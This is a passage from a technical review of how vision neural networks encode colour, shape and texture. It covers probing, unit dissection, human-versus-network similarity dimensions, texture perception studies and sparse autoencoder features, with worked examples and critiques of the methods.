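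A probe predicted positions from DINOv3's representation with an R² of 0.88, but positions accounted for only 18% of the representation's variance, compared with 2% in the untrained copy. From the smallest to the largest of the three versions of DINOv3 tested, the probe's R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the share of variance fell from 26% to 17%. A rising probe score therefore doesn't mean that a component is becoming more prominent in the representation.

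### Colour, shape and texture before and after training

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared trained networks with untrained ones to find out what training adds and removes. They generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Every combination was equally common, so an object's colour did not predict its shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks to classify the images by one component, then probed for all three. Each test image included a new value of at least one of the other components, so a network trained on colour had to classify the colours of objects with new shapes or textures.

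Shape, texture and colour could all be decoded above chance from untrained networks. Colour was the easiest, with perfect accuracy from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, followed by shape and then texture. Training a network to classify one component made that component easier to decode, unless accuracy was already perfect. The other two became harder to decode than before training, though accuracy stayed above chance. Someone who probed only a network trained on shape or texture could mistake the remaining colour information for something the network had learned, when training had reduced it.

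In photographs, components often predict each other, so Hermann and Lampinen also made images in which two components always occurred together and either one was enough to determine the label. When shape and colour were paired, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training, but shape was much less so. In some layers of AlexNet, shape was even harder to decode than before training. When shape and texture were paired, shape was easier to decode. In both pairings, the component that was easier to decode after training had also been easier to decode in the untrained networks, so being easy to decode at the start seems to give a component an advantage.

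The ranking probably depends on the images used. These textures were fine enough to identify within a 10 × 10 pixel square, and coarser or more distinctive ones might have ranked higher. Both architectures also predate current encoders, and all the networks learned from labels.

### Matching units to components

A probe can combine all the numbers in a vector. Researchers have also tried to work out which individual numbers, or units, carry each component.

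In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) repainted photographs in five textures each and compared pairs of the images. Some pairs showed the same photograph in two textures, so they shared shape, while others showed different kinds of object in the same texture. If a unit's values for the two images rise and fall together across the shape pairs, the unit probably carries shape. The method adds up these correlations for shape and for texture, then divides the units between shape, texture and everything else using a softmax, which turns scores into positive shares of a fixed total.

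| Network | Shape units | Texture units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-50, repainted ImageNet | 536 | 477 |
| BagNet, 9 × 9 pixel windows | 276 | 841 |

Each network has 2,048 units in this layer. The networks differ in the expected direction, but the numbers are not literal counts, because a softmax gives every component a share above zero, and a higher shape score lowers the texture share even if the other scores stay the same. The BagNet can't take in an outline wider than 9 pixels, yet it gets almost four-fifths as many shape units as the ordinary ResNet-50. "Shape" in this method includes anything that repainting leaves intact, such as short pieces of contour.

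Islam and colleagues tested whether a network's features encode an object's silhouette. They trained a small three-layer readout on frozen features to mark which pixels belonged to an object. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over object and background. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 79.8% with its features frozen and 82.2% when the whole network was trained on the task, so the frozen features held most of what the task needed. But an untrained ResNet-50 scored 58.0%. With a one-layer readout, the untrained network scored 48.0% and the ImageNet network 70.6%, so the score also depends on the power of the readout.

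The ResNet-50 trained on repainted images scored 76.4% on ordinary photographs, slightly below the ImageNet network, despite its much higher shape bias. On repainted photographs it scored 60.3%, compared with 45.7% for the ImageNet network. Training it to classify by shape seems to have made silhouettes easier to recover when texture is misleading, but not in general.

The earlier *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compares each unit's activations with image regions that people or software have labelled. The labels cover 11 colours, 47 textures and 32 materials, as well as parts, objects and scenes. The method finds the places where a unit's activation is in the top 0.5% and measures how well they overlap with each labelled concept. A unit counts as a detector for its best match if the overlap divided by the combined area exceeds 0.04.

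That threshold is low. If the highlighted region and the concept each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, since 8/192 is about 0.042. But the threshold can be too strict for common colours. Because the method highlights only about 0.5% of the total area, a unit that responded only to a colour covering 13% of all pixels would score at most 0.5/13, or about 0.038, and wouldn't count as a detector. Shape can't appear in the results because it isn't one of the labelled categories.

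Colour and texture detectors were most common in the early layers of AlexNet, and more part and object detectors appeared in the last convolutional layer. Self-supervised networks of the time had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One of these networks, trained to add colour to grey photographs, had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input had no colour.

Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. This reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information and a linear probe could do equally well on it. The individual units were therefore more interpretable than random directions. A component may also be easy to decode from many units together without having a detector of its own, so counting detectors and training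 a probe can give different results.

### Probing self-supervised encoders

In *Explaining Self-Supervised Image Representations with Visual Probing* (2021), Basaj, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues adapted tests from language research in which a probe predicts whether a sentence contains a certain word. They divided images into small regions of similar pixels, used a supervised GoogLeNet to group regions with similar features, and kept 100 of these groups as "visual words". They then used probes to predict which visual words an image contained, based on its vectors from four self-supervised encoders.

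The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random image containing the word above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. SimCLR v2 scored 0.800, BYOL 0.795, MoCo 0.790 and SwAV 0.761, although SwAV had the highest accuracy on ImageNet. Another probe had to detect whether one region of an image came from another photograph. Its scores were only 0.53 to 0.63, so the vectors gave little sign of whether the parts belonged together.

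In a user study, people judged that the five visual words the probes predicted best had distinct, uneven textures, while the five predicted worst had more uniform ones. Basaj and colleagues suggest that the encoders favour patterns. The evidence is weak because each visual word mixes colour, texture and shape, and distinctive patterns may be easier to predict from any network. The published comparison does not include an untrained encoder, so it cannot rule this out.

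Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested colour separately in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*. They collected photographs of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, such as yellow for bananas. They trained probes to predict one of ten colours and tested them on kinds of object not in the training set. Always choosing the most common colour would be right 14% of the time. They then repeated the test with greyscale photographs, after evening out the brightness so that it gave less of a clue to the colour.

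| Encoder | Accuracy on greyscale photographs | Drop from colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 41.5% | 34.9 points |
| SigLIP | 42.4% | 39.5 points |
| DINOv2 | 43.8% | 32.8 points |
| ViT-MAE | 40.3% | 35.3 points |
| Swin-V2 | 40.2% | 37.1 points |

Probes can easily decode colour from all five encoders' representations of colour photographs, with accuracies between about 76% and 82%. This holds for CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from captions, and for DINOv2 and ViT-MAE, which learned from images alone. But the probes could reach more than half of that accuracy on images without colour, so they must have relied on other properties that go with an object's usual colour, such as its material or its resemblance to familiar objects.

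The researchers checked this with recoloured photographs of objects, which they again converted to grey. A probe could still predict the object's usual colour but did little better than its baseline on the altered colour. So when a probe predicts "yellow" from a photograph of a banana, the vector may encode the yellow surface, the kind of object or both. To measure surface colour alone, researchers would need to keep the recoloured images in colour and probe for the new colour.

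A probe can have low accuracy even when the information is present, as the same study shows. Molmo and mPLUG-Owl are vision-language models, which answer questions about images by passing the output of an image encoder to a language model. Both started with a CLIP encoder. After training, linear probes on their encoders predicted objects much less accurately than probes on the original CLIP, and typical colours somewhat less accurately. Probes on later layers, which receive the image only through the encoder, recovered much of the lost accuracy. The information about objects must therefore still have been in the encoder's output, in a form that the probe on its averaged vectors couldn't extract.

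*What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) reports probes for aesthetic attributes that people rated in photographs, such as vivid colour. On nearly all of these attributes, probes on DINOv3 correlated less with the ratings than probes on the vision-language models Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. This is weak evidence about colour itself, because the ratings also depend on what people find attractive.

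### What the images offer

It helps to know whether colour would be useful for a task before asking whether an encoder uses it. Ge and colleagues' Humanoid Vision Engine addresses this question using their separate images for shape, texture and colour. It trains one ResNet-18 encoder on each kind of image, joins the three vectors and trains a small network to classify the result. For each class, it multiplies every number in the shape vector by the effect of a small change in that number on the class's probability, then adds up the products and sets negative totals to zero. It does the same for the texture and colour vectors, then averages over many images to get each component's contribution.

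By this measure, colour contributes most in a collection of bird photographs, where all the classes have feathers and similar shapes. This result describes how well colour distinguishes those birds after three encoders have learned from separated images. A model trained on whole photographs might tell the same birds apart by their wing markings.

A comparison with people illustrates the difference between the information in an image and the information an observer uses. Ge and colleagues chose three sets of categories as the easiest to tell apart by shape, texture or colour, then asked 109 people to classify the reduced images from these sets. Each cell gives the network's accuracy first, then people's.

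| Categories chosen for | Shape images | Texture images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90% / 90% | 84% / 49% | 71% / 17% |
| Texture | 64% / 33% | 81% / 40% | 65% / 11% |
| Colour | 70% / 32% | 73% / 20% | 82% / 47% |

Ge and colleagues call the results for people and networks similar. Both scored highest on the component that each image set was chosen for, but their scores were very different. On the colour images in the first set, people scored 17%, where guessing would give 8%, and the network scored far higher. The networks had trained on hundreds of reduced images per category, whereas people saw only two examples of each, so practice may explain much of the gap.

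In sound, the natural counterparts to shape, texture and colour are pitch, loudness and timbre, the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute playing the same note. In *Perceptually Aligning Representations of Music via Noise-Augmented Autoencoders*, Bjare, Cantisani and colleagues trained a network to compress music into vectors and rebuild it after noise was added to them. They report that the coarser structure of these vectors captured more of what listeners notice than it did with conventional training, and that this helped to estimate how surprising pitches are.

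### Why a decodable component may go unused

Training does little to remove a component that does no harm. The last layer of a ResNet-50 turns a vector of 2,048 numbers into 1,000 class scores by taking weighted sums, so the vector can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any score. If colour varied only along those directions, a probe could decode it perfectly but the classifier could not use it.

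The clearest experimental case comes from another part of Hermann and Lampinen's study, which measured decodability and use in the same small network. Its inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros rather than images. Half of each string contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum of the digits could extract, and the other half contained a difficult one, which required combining the digits in a more complex way. The difficult feature matched the correct label 90% of the time. The researchers varied how often the easy feature matched the label, from 50% (chance) to 100%.

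To test whether a network used an easy feature or a difficult one, researchers gave it inputs in which only one of the two still predicted the label. When the easy feature had matched the label only half the time in training, the network relied on the difficult one. But a probe could decode the easy feature from the last hidden layer with fairly high accuracy.

In contrast, probes could reliably decode the difficult feature only when the network was using it, and even non-linear probes did little better. If the same is true of images, decoding a simple component is weaker evidence that the network uses it than decoding a complex one. Colour was the easiest component to decode from Hermann and Lampinen's untrained image networks, so decoding colour may be especially weak evidence that a model uses it.

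PaliGemma, another vision-language model that Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva tested, may be a current example of a system that fails to use information it has. They showed it greyscale photographs and asked for each object's typical colour. It answered correctly for 4.1% of the objects, although a probe on its internal vectors reached 43.2%. Molmo, with a similar probe score of 42.7%, answered correctly for 44.5%. However, always answering "white" would have scored 14%, so PaliGemma may not have handled the question as intended. The researchers treat this test only as an illustration.

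## Components recovered from similarities and compared with human perception

Researchers must choose a component before they train a probe, but they can fit similarity dimensions to the similarities between images and name the dimensions afterwards. The same procedure works on people's similarity judgements, so researchers can compare an encoder's components with those of human perception.

### Choosing the odd one out

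Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues made this comparison for VGG-16, a CNN trained to classify ImageNet photographs, in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (2024; journal version 2025). In their task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. The third image affects which similarity counts. A strawberry and a fire engine may seem alike next to a white pillow because both are red, but if a slice of bread replaces the pillow, the strawberry probably seems more like the bread.

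The human data were 4.7 million existing odd-one-out judgements on triplets drawn from 1,854 images, each showing a different kind of object. VGG-16 can't do this task itself, so the researchers simulated its choices. They used 24,102 images of the same kinds of object and drew 20 million triplets at random from over two trillion possible ones. They took each image's 4,096-number vector from the layer just before the class scores and calculated the dot product of each pair in a triplet. The pair with the largest product counted as the most similar, and the remaining image was the odd one out. Unlike cosine similarity, a dot product also grows with the length of the vectors, so an image that activates many units strongly will tend to count as similar to many others.

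They then fitted a list of non-negative scores, y, to each image. Given three images i, j and k, the fitted model assigns the pair i, j this probability of being the most similar:

exp(yᵢ · yⱼ) / [exp(yᵢ · yⱼ) + exp(yᵢ · yₖ) + exp(yⱼ · yₖ)]

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices probable, while a penalty pushes most scores towards zero. Training starts with 150 dimensions and drops those on which too few objects score clearly above zero.

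An invented example with two dimensions, "red" and "food", shows how the scores produce a choice. The first number in each cell is the score for red and the second is for food.

| | Strawberry | Fire engine | Bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Network | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |

For people, the dot product is 1×0 + 2×2 = 4 for the strawberry and the bread, 1 for the strawberry and the fire engine, and 0 for the fire engine and the bread. The fire engine is therefore the odd one out with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6/58.3, or 94%. For the network, the dot product is 4 for the strawberry and the fire engine and 1 for the strawberry and the bread, so the bread is the odd one out with the same probability.

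The real data gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. Similarities rebuilt from the network's dimensions captured 84% of the variance in its original similarities. The human dimensions captured 83% on a set of 48 objects, or 91% of what was possible given the noise in people's answers. Non-negative, sparse scores avoid most of the rotation problem but don't guarantee a unique solution. Mahner and colleagues therefore repeated the fitting 32 times from different random starts and kept the run whose dimensions reappeared most consistently in the others.

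### What people called the dimensions

Twelve people suggested up to five names for each of the network's dimensions after looking at images with high and middling scores on it. The names included "green", "white", "transparent", "round" and "stringy", as well as "food-related" and "technology-related". For the human dimensions, the researchers reused names from an earlier study of the same judgements.

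Two members of the laboratory then rated each dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Semantic dimensions concern what an object is or what people know about it, such as whether it is an animal. The two raters agreed 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the disagreements. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while far more of the network's were visual or mixed.

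The difference also appeared in ResNet-50, DenseNet, CLIP and a ResNet-50 trained with Barlow Twins, so it isn't specific to VGG-16 or to training with class labels. It was smaller in CLIP, which learns from captions. Within VGG-16, it was largest in the early layers.

One possible explanation is that people judged only the object, while the network's vector also reflected the background. To test this, the researchers asked new participants to judge 300 triplets, telling some to attend to the object and others to the whole image. Choices agreed about as well between the two groups as within the object group. The instruction therefore made little difference, although people may have focused on the object whatever they were told.

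Several of VGG-16's dimensions corresponded to simple shapes, such as round, box-like and tube-like. The network's representation therefore groups objects partly by shape, even though the network mostly chose texture in the cue-conflict test. The ratings combine colour, shape and texture in one visual group, so they can't show which contributes most.

### Checks on the network's dimensions

The fitted scores exist only for images that appeared in the triplets. To test new or altered images, Mahner and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict each score from the 4,096 activations. R² was above 0.75 for every dimension and above 0.85 for most. This good fit is reassuring but not surprising, because the scores came from dot products of those same activations.

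The regression let them run three common checks on a dimension's name. They made heat maps of the regions that most affected a dimension's predicted score, and these regions generally fitted the name. They also used an image generator to produce 100,000 random images, then ran an optimiser on the highest-scoring ones to raise the score further and concentrate it on one dimension. The resulting pictures also matched the names.

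The third check was to edit photographs by turning a white toilet black, making a set of bottles more curved and changing the background behind a manhole cover. The predicted scores mostly moved as the names implied. Editing is the most informative of the three checks because it changes one property and leaves the others alone, whereas in ordinary photographs a high score for "white" could come from the kinds of object that are usually white. But the published examples cover only one image for each property.

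### Where matching dimensions diverge

The correlation between the human and network similarity matrices was 0.55. When the researchers matched each human dimension with the network dimension most correlated with it, the highest correlations were about 0.80 and the rest declined gradually. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of its similarity to the human matrix, so the overall match doesn't depend on a few shared components.

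Even on the well-matched dimensions, some images scored high for people and low for the network, or the reverse. On the animal dimension, people's scores were high for all the animals, but the network's were very low for some animals and high for cages, wire mesh and some natural objects. In the network, a dimension for string-like things also included objects that weren't string-like but may have shared thin, curved lines.

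These dimensions had seemed interpretable in the usual visual checks, which use the highest-scoring images and generated pictures to show what raises a score most. Those images can all be of animals even if mesh also raises the score moderately and some animals don't raise it at all. Finding such exceptions requires an independent standard for which images should score highly, and here the human dimension provided it.

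If VGG-16 places animals near cages and mesh, a dimension that gives high scores to all three describes the network's similarities accurately, but "animal" is the wrong name for it. A dimension that perfectly matched the human one would be easier to name, but would not necessarily describe the network better.

A match in behaviour is weaker evidence still. In the invented example, suppose the three images are a strawberry, a tomato and a blue bicycle. The strawberry and the tomato both score (1, 2) for people and (2, 1) for the network, and the bicycle scores (0, 0) for both. The dot product of the strawberry and the tomato is 5 in each case, so people and the network both pick the bicycle as the odd one out with 99% probability. But 4 of the 5 comes from food for people and from red for the network. A researcher who compared only choices or similarities would find perfect agreement here,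 and would discover the difference only with a triplet such as the one with the fire engine and the bread.

Mahner and colleagues looked for this kind of hidden difference by removing one dimension at a time and recalculating the probability of the choice. In the bread triplet, red is the dimension that matters most to the network's choice. Removing it from the network's scores leaves dot products of 0, 1 and 0, and the probability that the bread is the odd one out falls from 94% to 1/(1 + e + 1), or 21%. Removing food instead raises the probability to 96%.

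Across 10 million real triplets, the dimension that most influenced the choice was most often semantic for people and visual or mixed for the network. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions.

The removal test changes only the fitted scores, so VGG-16's activations and class labels stay the same. The choices are also simulated from dot products, whereas VGG-16's real output comes from a further layer that weights the activations differently for each class. The test therefore shows which dimensions account for the network's similarities, but not that VGG-16 uses redness to recognise a strawberry.

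### Factorising any similarity matrix

The odd-one-out method needs choices, which researchers have to simulate for a network. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, work directly from a matrix S of similarities between images. Their method, SRF, looks for a matrix W of non-negative scores, with one row per image, that minimises

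½ ‖M ⊙ (S − WWᵀ)‖²

The matrix M contains a 1 for each measured similarity and a 0 for each missing one. Missing values therefore don't affect the fit, and W still predicts them. This matters for human data, since people can rarely judge every pair.

The number of dimensions is usually unknown. The standard way to choose it is to hide some of the similarities, fit W to the rest with different numbers of dimensions, and keep the number whose fit best predicts the hidden values. A fit with too few dimensions misses real structure, and one with too many starts to reproduce noise.

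Testing models on hidden entries can fail for similarity matrices because the entries depend on each other. Suppose there is only one dimension, on which images A, B and C score 2, 3 and 4, and the similarity of two images is the product of their scores. The similarity of A to itself is 4, of A to B is 6, and of A to C is 8. If the similarity of B to C is hidden, it can be calculated from the other three as 6 × 8/4 = 12, so predicting it isn't an independent test. The same happens with more dimensions once enough entries are visible. In a matrix without noise, every model with at least the true number of dimensions then predicts the hidden entries perfectly, so the test can't be used to choose between them.

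Mahner and colleagues therefore discard some entries before the test begins, so that the training entries will be too few to determine the hidden ones. They estimate the smallest share of entries that preserves at least 90% of the matrix's main structure, and train on about that share.

It isn't clear that the procedure achieves this. For a CLIP encoder and 1,854 images, it trains on about 71% of the pairs, or 1.2 million. A theorem in the same paper implies that for 40 dimensions and without noise, as few as 73,000 suitably placed entries in the similarity matrix can determine the rest. The evidence that the procedure works comes from simulations, in which it found the true number of dimensions more accurately than two standard methods.

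In the simulations, SRF also recovered the dimensions accurately when each item scored highly on only a few of them, and moderate noise did little harm. Recovery got worse as more items scored on many dimensions at once, as with the two scarves that were both striped and red. This problem may be common in photographs, where almost every object has some shape, texture and colour.

Another set of simulations compared SRF with the usual test of whether a known property, such as being an animal, contributes to a similarity matrix. The usual test correlates the whole matrix with one built from that property alone. SRF detected properties at higher noise levels than the usual test did, especially properties that contributed little to the similarities. However, the simulations gave SRF the true number of dimensions, which researchers wouldn't know in a real study.

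They then applied the method to data from people, brains and an encoder. To measure reliability, they fitted each matrix from 30 random starts, matched the dimensions of different runs on half of the items, and correlated the matched dimensions on the other half.

| Data | Items | Dimensions | Variance in similarities explained | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's arrangements of images | 92 | 2 | 67% | above 0.99 |
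| People's odd-one-out choices | 1,854 | 35 | 61% | 0.96 |
| CLIP encoder | 1,854 | 40 | 88% | 0.94 |
| Recordings from monkeys' visual cortex | 1,854 | 78 | 98% | 0.91 |
| One person's brain scans | 9,841 | 78 | 99% | 0.82 |

CLIP's dimensions included colours as well as semantic properties such as being alive. The encoder dates from 2021, although the analysis is new.

High reliability means that the algorithm keeps finding similar dimensions in the same matrix, not that another method would find them. The 4.7 million human choices gave 68 dimensions in the earlier study, 66 in a published set by another method and 35 with SRF. Yet SRF's 35 dimensions predicted 63.97% of new choices, and the published 66 predicted 64.12%. Guessing would give 33%, and people agreed with each other 68% of the time. Predictive accuracy therefore can't settle whether, for example, redness and orangeness are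 two components of human perception or one. Mahner and colleagues warn that surplus dimensions may look meaningful even when they only describe noise.

They also argue that choosing slightly the wrong number of dimensions causes little error. Their proof gives a minimum for this error, and the minimum grows slowly as the choice gets further from the correct number. If the number of dimensions is twice what it should be, for example, the error is at least 3.5% of the total squared size of the scores. But a small minimum doesn't rule out a large error, so the simulations support this claim better than the proof does.

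The way researchers turn vectors into similarities matters too. CLIP's vectors contain negative numbers, so SRF uses

similarity = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between two vectors and σ is 0.4 times the median distance. Two images at the median distance have a similarity of exp(−3.125), or 0.04, and two at half that distance have a similarity of 0.46. The dimensions therefore mostly explain which images are close neighbours. A component that separates large groups, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, could have less influence on them than it has on the distances themselves.

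SRF also learns dimensions separately for each similarity matrix. Researchers comparing people with an encoder must still match the two sets of dimensions afterwards, as in the odd-one-out study, and check whether dimensions with the same name cover the same images.

### Human judgements of texture

The photographs in these studies show whole objects, in which texture varies along with other properties. Two studies from 2026 instead used images of textures to test whether networks organise textures as people do.

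The earlier one, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, examined 12 CNNs trained on ImageNet. It used 5,640 photographs in 47 classes that people had labelled with words such as "striped", "woven" and "bumpy". The researchers described each photograph by a Gram matrix, the kind of summary that style transfer uses to copy a texture:

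Gᵢⱼ = Σₘ Fᵢₘ Fⱼₘ

Here Fᵢₘ is the strength of feature i at position m. If two features respond with strengths (1, 0, 1, 0) across four positions, their entry is 2. If the second responds with (0, 1, 0, 1) instead, the entry is 0, because the features never occur together. Shuffling the positions changes neither result, so the matrix records which features occur together but not where.

An algorithm then sorted the photographs into 47 clusters by the distances between their Gram matrices. The best clustering shared about 2.7 of a possible 5.5 bits of information with the human labels, about as much as correctly sorting the photographs into six or seven equal groups would. The matrices may still contain the rest of the information. For example, a linear probe might identify woven textures from the matrices even if those textures don't form a cluster.

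The study also compared these results with Brain-Score, a set of tests that measure how well a network predicts brain activity and behaviour in object recognition. The correlation with the average Brain-Score was −0.13 (p = 0.68). De Paolis and colleagues conclude that a network can be a good model of human object recognition without organising textures as people do. However, the study included only 12 networks, five of them versions of ResNet, and with a sample that small a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant. The result makes a strong relationship unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

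The human side of that study consists of existing labels. De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, collected new judgements from 51 people. From each of the 5,640 photographs, they made three artificial textures of decreasing complexity:

- A texture that matches the photograph's Gram matrices in VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16. It keeps the colours and much of the recognisable content.
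- A grey texture that matches a fixed set of statistics about the photograph's patterns at different scales and orientations.
- A pattern of black and white squares that matches one statistic about neighbouring pixels.

On each trial, participants saw three grey images for a fifth of a second and had to pick the odd one out. Two were of the same kind, such as photographs, and the third was of another kind, such as a pattern of squares. All three came from the same class, so a trial might contain only textures based on "braided" photographs. Participants easily picked out the odd image when the other two were patterns of squares, but they found it hard to separate the photographs from the two more complex kinds of artificial texture.

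The researchers measured whether images that are neighbours in a network's representation space for one kind of texture remain neighbours for another. They took each photograph's nearest neighbour and checked where the artificial versions of those two images ranked among each other's neighbours. The measure is near 0 if the closest pairs stay closest and near 1 if the ranks are random. The four kinds of texture form six pairs, so each network has six values to compare with six average human accuracies.

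| Network | Type | Correlation with people | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Vision transformer | 0.96 | 0.003 |
| DINOv2 | Vision transformer | 0.96 | 0.002 |
| iGPT | Transformer that predicts pixels | 0.94 | 0.006 |
| VGG-19 | CNN | 0.66 | 0.15 |

De Paolis and colleagues conclude that the three transformers represent textures more like people do, and suggest that architecture is the main reason. The differences between the correlations are striking, but each correlation is based on only six pairs, which can't support much of this. Three of the pairs include the simple patterns of squares, which people found the easiest to tell from the rest. A network could therefore get a high correlation largely by treating the squares differently from the rest. Six pairs are also too few to show reliably that a correlation of 0.96 is higher than one of 0.66.

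The human task and the network measure also test different things. People had to tell two kinds of texture apart, whereas the network measure compares how each kind is arranged internally. Suppose a network moved every artificial texture the same distance in the same direction from its photograph. Each texture would keep the same neighbours within its kind, so the measure would be near 0, as if the two kinds were alike, even though a simple classifier could separate them perfectly. Something like this may be happening, because linear probes trained on the photographs failed to classify the artificial versions. Participants also saw only grey images, while the networks seem to have received the photographs in colour.

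The evidence that architecture causes the difference is weaker still because the study includes only one CNN, VGG-19. The researchers expect other CNNs to behave the same way but did not test them. They also state that all four networks were trained on ImageNet, but the original CLIP was trained on captioned images from the internet, so training data could explain part of the difference. A better test would compare a CNN and a transformer trained on the same images with the same loss, and would include many more kinds of texture.

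### An observer model of image quality

Another approach is to fit the dimensions directly to human judgements. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (Zhao, Lin and Zhu, 2026) studies how people decide which of two altered images is closer to an original, using alterations such as blur, noise, compression and colour changes.

The model starts from CORnet-S, a CNN whose four blocks partly predict activity in four areas of the primate visual system. A linear map reduces 960 of its features to a small number of dimensions, so each image becomes a point. People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the model adds random noise around each point. On each simulated trial, it draws one noisy position for the original and one for each altered image, then picks the altered image whose position is closer to the original's.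 Training adjusts the map, the noise and the weight of each dimension until the model picks each altered image about as often as people do.

Fewer than ten dimensions were enough for judgements about distortions such as blur. Images from a text-to-image generator, which can differ in content, required about ten times as many. Features from the block that corresponds to the highest visual area made the model slightly worse at judging distortions but clearly better at judging generated images. People may therefore rely on different components for different questions. If so, no single list of human dimensions would suit every comparison with an encoder.

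The model's choices matched people's on 68.8% of judgements in one collection of distorted images and 71.0% in another. Two people agreed 73.1% and 68.7% of the time, respectively. A model can score higher than a second person by always choosing the more popular answer. If 80% of people choose image A, two random people agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that always chooses A matches 80% of people. The highest possible scores were 79.7% and 76.6%, so the model left some consistent human preferences unexplained. Colour changes were among the harder cases, with 63.4% agreement out of a possible 76.4%.

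Naming the model's dimensions would require care, because if the model uses ordinary straight-line distance, its axes can be rotated without changing any of the distances. The model can also learn other kinds of distance, for which the axes do matter.

Training fits the linear map to human answers, so a good match shows, as with a probe, that CORnet-S's features contain the information needed to predict those answers. The model's few dimensions describe what people pay attention to when they compare images, but CORnet-S may give them little weight when it classifies an object.

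## Internal features and what happens when they are removed

A component that matches human judgements may still have no influence on how a network classifies an object. Researchers can test this by removing the component inside the network and measuring what changes. They first have to find something to remove, which in recent work on vision is usually an attention head or a sparse autoencoder feature.

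### How a sparse autoencoder works

A vision transformer keeps one vector for each patch of the image and usually another, the class token, for the image as a whole. Each layer updates all of these vectors. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite the vectors from one layer. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the basic version as

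z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the original vector, z is a much longer list of activations, and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and a direction together with its activation is called a feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σₖ zₖ

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most activations to 0.

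In an invented example, the vector for a patch is (3, 0.2), where the first number represents stripes and the second represents redness. The autoencoder has three features. For each one, it takes the dot product of the vector with the feature's direction, subtracts 0.5 and applies ReLU.

| Feature | Direction | Before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (1, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Plain | (−1, 0) | −3.5 | 0 |
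| Red | (0, 1) | −0.3 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2.5 × (1, 0) = (2.5, 0), and its squared error is 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.25 and the total loss is 0.54. In the reconstruction, the stripes are too weak and the trace of red is missing, which matters when researchers start to edit it. A common variant, the TopK autoencoder, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

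### Naming the features

An autoencoder produces numbered features, which people usually name by looking at the images that activate them most strongly. In the largest effort of this kind in vision, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), annotators named about 6,600 features, 200 from every layer of DINOv2, CLIP and a vision transformer trained with labels. The annotators saw the patches with the highest activations as well as the whole images, because many features in early layers activate on only one or two patches.

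The identified features included ripple patterns, V shapes, horizontal lines, hands and watermarks. In all three encoders, colours and lines were more common in the early layers, and objects and their parts in the later ones. One feature in the label-trained transformer's first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies within a single patch. Another feature, a few layers later, detects the foreheads of many kinds of animal.

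The annotators counted a feature as "shape" if it responded to a distinct geometric shape, such as a circle, within a patch. A patch is only 14 or 16 pixels wide in these encoders, so this category has little to do with an object's outline. A feature that detects the outline of a teapot would probably count as an object feature. The number of shape features is therefore a poor measure of how well an encoder represents shape in the sense of the cue-conflict test or the visual anagrams.

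Sixteen people with no experience in the field rated features and ordinary units of the network without knowing which were which. They found the features easier to interpret at every layer. The middle layers were the hardest, partly because features there responded to things like the narrow space between two objects.

The evidence for curve detectors comes from artificial images as well as examples. When shown drawn curves at different angles, each detector fired at a particular angle, and together the detectors covered the full circle.

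The study also used a gradient-based approximation to estimate how features in one layer contribute to features in the next. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the most important features in layers 0 to 5 responded to green. Detectors for round shapes appeared at layer 6, detectors for round fruit by layer 8, and a feature that fired only for Granny Smiths at layer 9. This is one image and the links are approximate, so it is an example of how colour and shape can combine rather than a general rule.

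Olson and colleagues found little feature activation in the early layers of DINOv2, which seems to conflict with these results. But they trained their autoencoders only on the class token, and colours and lines are mostly in the patch vectors. Their main measure also suits object categories better than perceptual components. To compute it, they take all the ImageNet classes that activate a feature, find the smallest category in a dictionary of concepts that contains them, and calculate the share of that category's classes that activate the feature. A feature for whales can score 1, but a feature for stripes might fire for zebras and striped scarves, whose smallest shared category is very large, so it would score close to 0.

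By this measure, 479 of 491,520 features scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of 61,440 ordinary units. The autoencoders find categories that random directions don't, but only about one feature in a thousand scores this high.

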